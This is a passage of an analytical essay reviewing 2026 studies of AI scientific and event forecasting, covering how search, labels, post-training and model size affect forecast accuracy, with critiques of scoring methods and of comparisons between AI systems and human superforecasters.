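Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tried to measure how much of the error comes from missing knowledge. They collected 4,760 scientific advances made public between January 2024 and March 2026, mostly from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and lists of prominent AI papers. They turned these into four kinds of question:

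- whether a stated result will appear by a given date;
- which of four technical approaches will achieve it;
- what method could achieve it, in the model's own words;
- in which month it will become public.

A predicted date scores e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so an exact answer scores 1 and a seven-month miss scores 0.5. On a question about a pair of drugs that act on an opioid receptor, GPT-5.4 predicted that the result would appear in November 2029. It appeared in December 2025, so the prediction scored 0.01.

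Wu and colleagues then gave models 500 of the advances under three conditions: without search, with a search limited to pages from before a cutoff date, and with unrestricted search. They call the gain from limited search the knowledge gap, so here the term means a difference between two scores rather than a particular missing fact. The further gain from unrestricted search is the forecasting gap. For date questions about advances made after each model's knowledge cutoff, the results were:

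| Model | No search | Limited search | Unrestricted search | Knowledge gap | Forecasting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge can't fully explain the poor forecasts. That is reasonable, but the forecasting gap is not a measure of poor judgment. Unrestricted search can find the published paper and its date. A perfect forecaster limited to earlier pages would still have a gap, because nobody can know years ahead in which month a paper will come out. Useful earlier facts that the limited search failed to find also add to the gap.

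The size of the forecasting gap depends heavily on how well a model looks things up. With limited search, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 forecast about equally well, scoring 0.31 and 0.28. But GPT-5.4's gap is four times as large because it was much better at finding the answer once the answer was online.

The knowledge gap has a similar problem for advances made before GPT-5.4's August 2025 cutoff. Limited search raised its date score on these advances from 0.28 to 0.72, almost as high as unrestricted search did, so the limited search could probably find the papers too. The score of 0.28 without search is more informative, because GPT-5.4's training text probably mentioned many of these papers, yet the model dated them hardly better than papers that came out after its training ended. That looks like ordinary missing knowledge, whether the model never stored the dates or couldn't recall them.

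Limited search didn't help GPT-5.4 with later advances on two of the other tasks. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 77% on the choice of approach and from 53% to 49% on the yes-or-no questions. With only 123 advances in this group, either drop could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that the model was held back by not knowing the earlier literature.

The study's evidence of poor judgment is also weaker than it looks. All six models tended to predict dates that were too late, by a median of 4 months for Llama 3.3 and 26 months for GPT-4o. But the set included only advances that had happened by March 2026, so even a forecaster who reasonably allowed for the chance that a discovery might take ten years would appear to predict dates that were too late.

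The yes-or-no questions have a different fault, which is that some of the claims marked false may be true. Wu and colleagues made the "no" questions by altering true claims, for example by adding "for particle sizes below 2 nm" to a finding about metal catalysts. The catalyst paper's abstract doesn't mention that size limit, but this doesn't show that the altered claim is false. Even with unrestricted search, GPT-5.4 got only 60% of the yes-or-no questions right, so its 49% on later advances without search is weak evidence of how well it forecasts.

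Wu and colleagues also gave people the same evidence as GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI. The people got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5%, but the people had more recent background knowledge. GPT-4o's training text ends in October 2023, while the people had lived through the following years and answered after many of the advances were public. The researchers told them to skip any advances they recognized, but they could still draw on a general sense of how fast the field had moved.

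### Forecasts about invented worlds

A cleaner way to study judgment is to ask about a world that no training text describes and put the relevant facts in the prompt. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, did this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. They had computer players play a game, stopped it at a certain turn and gave each language model a report of about 350 lines on the state of the world. The model then forecast quantities such as a civilization's treasury at later turns.

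For each quantity, the model gave five values, including one that it thought the outcome had a 90% chance of falling below. Merrill and colleagues scored these distributions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and y is the actual outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for "Will the outcome be at most z?", added up over every possible z. Lower is better.

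The study compared the forecasting accuracy of 28 models with their ranking on a general index of capability. At the shortest forecast horizon, more capable models did better, with a rank correlation of +0.67. At the longest, they did worse, with a correlation of −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). The reversal appeared for quantities that can collapse, such as the treasury, which fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the worlds, but not for the number of technologies, which can't fall. The more capable models had raised their highest estimates in line with the growth so far, and those estimates were far too high when the growth ended.

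To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew rapidly until a public-health measure slowed transmission. The models received the first 60 days as unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models again did worse (−0.62). When the series grew in a straight line before a similar drop, more capable models did better (+0.61). The reversal therefore required accelerating growth as well as a sudden drop.

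Models that differ in capability also differ in developer, age and training text, so the researchers ran a narrower test on Meta's Llama 3.1. They compared versions with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. All four versions continued the same 100 simulated epidemics. The median CRPS at 210 days was:

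| Size | Before post-training | After post-training | Epidemics in which post-training made the error at least 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| 405 billion parameters | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |

Larger size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and the two together made them far worse than either did alone. On straight-line series, all four medians were between 5 and 7. The larger Llama can almost certainly recall more facts, since recall improves with size, but that didn't prevent its forecasts from being worse here.

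### Naming what the numbers describe

The models in the epidemic test were not told that the numbers were infections, so the result is not yet evidence of poor judgment. The most extreme forecasts from the 405-billion-parameter version were for many more cases than there are people on Earth, which no one forecasting an epidemic should accept. Merrill and colleagues therefore repeated the test with labels, which comes close to adding the missing fact.

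The effect of labels varied by subject. Labels giving the country and start date of COVID-19 outbreaks changed the correlation between capability and accuracy from −0.49 to +0.39. Labels raised the correlation by 0.86 for American house prices, 0.36 for measles and 0.24 for the simulated epidemics. They made no difference for 12 episodes of hyperinflation, although the models knew about those episodes. When asked what had been happening to the economy in each case, four of the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers.

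The clearest case of poor judgment is a forecast by Claude Opus 4.6 for Brazil in the late 1980s. The model wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices, but it gave that possibility almost no weight and followed the trend. Its middle estimate was about seven million times the eventual figure, an error it would have avoided by taking the possible reform into account.

Merrill and colleagues conclude that knowing the subject doesn't reliably help, but their evidence only partly supports this. They report how labels changed the correlation between capability and accuracy, but not how much labels changed each model's error. The correlation would stay the same if a label halved every model's error. They also tested only whether models knew if a crisis was under way. A forecaster needs to know how such crises usually end, and how soon, which a model might not know even if it can tell that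 a crisis is under way.

The researchers chose the house-price, hyperinflation and COVID-19 series because the trends in them had broken, so those results can't show how often models fail in this way. The measles data are better for that purpose because they cover 1,339 outbreaks, both severe and mild, in American states from 1928 to 1962. More capable models still did worse on them at 20 weeks (correlation −0.41). Telling the models in one sentence that the numbers described a communicable disease weakened the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08 among the models that completed both versions. For measles, at least, much of the apparent failure of judgement came from not knowing what the numbers were.

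### Why one threshold hides the error

Yes-or-no questions test a forecast at a single threshold, such as whether cases will exceed 200. Suppose the outcome is 100 cases. One forecaster gives a 90% chance to 100 cases and a 10% chance to 1,000, while another gives 95% to 100 cases and 5% to 100,000.

| Forecaster | Brier score for "more than 200 cases?" | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 1,000 | 0.01 | 9 |
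| 5% chance of 100,000 | 0.0025 | 250 |

The second forecaster scores better on the yes-or-no question but 28 times worse on the whole distribution. The Brier score doesn't measure how far above 200 the wrong guess lies, which would matter a great deal to a hospital ordering beds.

The same thing happened with the game forecasts. When Merrill and colleagues used the models' distributions to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a quantity would be above its median, more capable models did better (+0.50), but they did worse when the same distributions were scored by CRPS (−0.51). On measles, more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds the researchers tried, which ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes and were all far from the extreme overestimates.

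More capable models do forecast growth better in one respect, however. On average, only 21% of measles outcomes at 16 weeks fell below the models' 90th-percentile forecasts, so most estimates were too low, but the more capable models came closer to the correct 90%. Their poor CRPS therefore probably comes from a minority of enormous overestimates. Most public forecasting tests use yes-or-no questions, and a model could do very well on them while still making errors of this kind.

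### Right answers without the right evidence

A model can get a yes-or-no question right by luck, so a correct forecast doesn't show that it had the facts it needed. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) examined the evidence behind correct and incorrect forecasts. They gave each model a simulated date halfway through the question's lifetime and hid every article published after it. They also removed questions that had opened before a model's knowledge cutoff, which left 525 answers from six models.

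| What the model could use | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing but its weights | 58.7% |
| Articles up to the simulated date | 68.8% |
| The same articles, plus a diagram of causes that the model had to draw | 64.4% |
| Articles up to the day before the outcome, plus the diagram | 74.7% |
| Live web search, after the outcome | 88.8% |

Removing the older questions changed GPT-5.4's accuracy the most. Without any documents, it answered 69.2% of all 120 questions correctly, but only 52.7% of the 55 that opened after its cutoff. It therefore got 83% of the 65 older questions right. Some of the older questions may have been easier, but the drop suggests that the model was recalling their outcomes rather than forecasting them.

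Giving the models news articles reduced the number of wrong answers from 217 to 164, a net drop of about a quarter. With news up to the day before the outcome, 133 answers were still wrong. These errors can't all count as poor judgment, because some of the outcomes were probably still uncertain and the collection may have lacked the right article for others.

To judge the evidence models used in their forecasts, Chi and colleagues had a model gather articles and build a timeline of causes after each question was settled. They then measured the share of a forecaster's cited sources that appeared in this collection. For models that searched but drew no diagram, the share was 63.7% for correct forecasts and 61.5% for incorrect ones. Models that got a question wrong had found nearly as much relevant material as those that got it right, which suggests that they differed in how they used it, or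 in luck. When models also drew a diagram, the gap was wider, with 62.6% for correct forecasts and 48.0% for incorrect ones.

The diagrams for correct forecasts included only 10.8% of the five most influential events in the reference timeline, or about half an event per question, and those for incorrect forecasts included 8.0%. These figures are probably too low, because the timelines run up to the outcome and can include events that had not happened by the simulated date. Human reviewers also accepted only 68% of the 492 timeline events they checked. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a forecast was a lucky guess, but accuracy alone is poor evidence of sound reasoning.

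### Training judgment on fixed facts

If a developer supplies the same documents before and after training, any improvement has to come from the model. The forecasting company Mantic ran an experiment of this kind, which Thinking Machines published in March 2026. In Mantic's system, research agents search for information about a question and summarize it, and then a prediction model reads the summary and gives a probability. The prediction model has a tool for combining several scenarios, each with its own estimate of when the event might happen.

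Mantic trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as the prediction model on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?". It wrote the research summaries once, before training began, and rewarded the model according to its Brier score. The test used questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The score for each question is

100 × (1 + log₂ p),

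where p is the probability given to what actually happened. Answering 0.5 scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering 18.8%, the share of such questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, scores 22.3.

Training with research and tools raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. A forecaster would get about the same two scores by always giving the true outcome a probability of 0.65 and 0.69, respectively. Training a second copy on ten thousand examples without research or tools added only 3 points, leaving it below the 38.6 that the untrained model scored with the tool and one research summary per question.

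The experiment suggests that missing information and poor judgment both limit the model's forecasts, and that information and judgment are each more valuable when the model has more of the other. Training added more than twice as many points when the model had evidence as when it did not. The error here therefore cannot be split exactly into a share due to missing facts and a share due to poor judgment.

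The copy without research also lacked the scenario tool, so information doesn't account for the whole difference between the two copies. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, which includes the months of the test, so the model could have learned how events in spring 2025 turned out. In that case, some of the 7-point gain comes from knowledge rather than judgment.

The final score still gives some evidence about the effect of model size. Larger models usually recall more facts, so gpt-oss-120b should know fewer obscure ones than the largest commercial models, but it matched them once it had research and training. OpenForecaster, with 8 billion parameters, also performed comparably to larger models. But as with Levy's small models, neither result shows whether the model could have supplied the background facts by itself.

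### Forecasting systems against people

The best AI forecasting systems now perform about as well as the best people on standard questions. Metaculus compares them in a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where 0 would mean that the two teams did equally well:

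| Season | Bots relative to professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The p-value for the summer gap is 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. A modest real difference could also produce this result, so it doesn't prove that the teams are equal. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the previous season.

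Results on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, are similar. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and others, according to Epoch AI, are generated automatically from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares the models with superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. Most of these forecasters are specialized systems from forecasting companies, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. Alexander reports that experts still think AI is worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election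 result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

On ForecastBench's market questions, models can see the current price. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that systems may be copying these prices, and cites a correlation of 0.994 for GPT-4.5. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the August leaderboard had scored worse than the price they were given. None had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of comparisons. The median superforecaster hadn't either, so this weakness is in the test and isn't specific to AI.

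### Why near-parity can hide gaps

These results measure whole systems, which can use information that their language models lack. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, a bot that paired Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search came 33rd among the 54 most active participants in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. Preseen's system came third in the same contest, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with the company. The rankings don't separate the effect of a model's knowledge from the effects of the searching, prompting and averaging around it.

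A market price can make up for a fact that the model doesn't know. If traders know that the Australian Grand Prix is in Melbourne, the price of a contract on a rain delay reflects Melbourne's weather. A model that copies the price will forecast well even if it believes that the race is in Adelaide.

Combining several forecasts can also cancel the effect of a gap. If three of ten bots wrongly place the race in Adelaide and forecast 0.3, while the other seven forecast 0.6, the median is still 0.6. Someone who uses only one of those three bots gets the bad forecast.

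Professionals look things up too, so if a search-equipped system ties with them, it mostly means the two are about equally good at finding and weighing information. Neither has to know the host city beforehand.

Gaps may also be too rare to change an average score much. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. Suppose a model had a serious gap on 15 of them, and each gap added 0.09 to its expected Brier score on that question, as the wrong city does in the Grand Prix example. Its average would rise by only 0.0045, which chance could easily hide. Someone who asked the same model mainly about provincial elections might meet such a gap in half of their questions.
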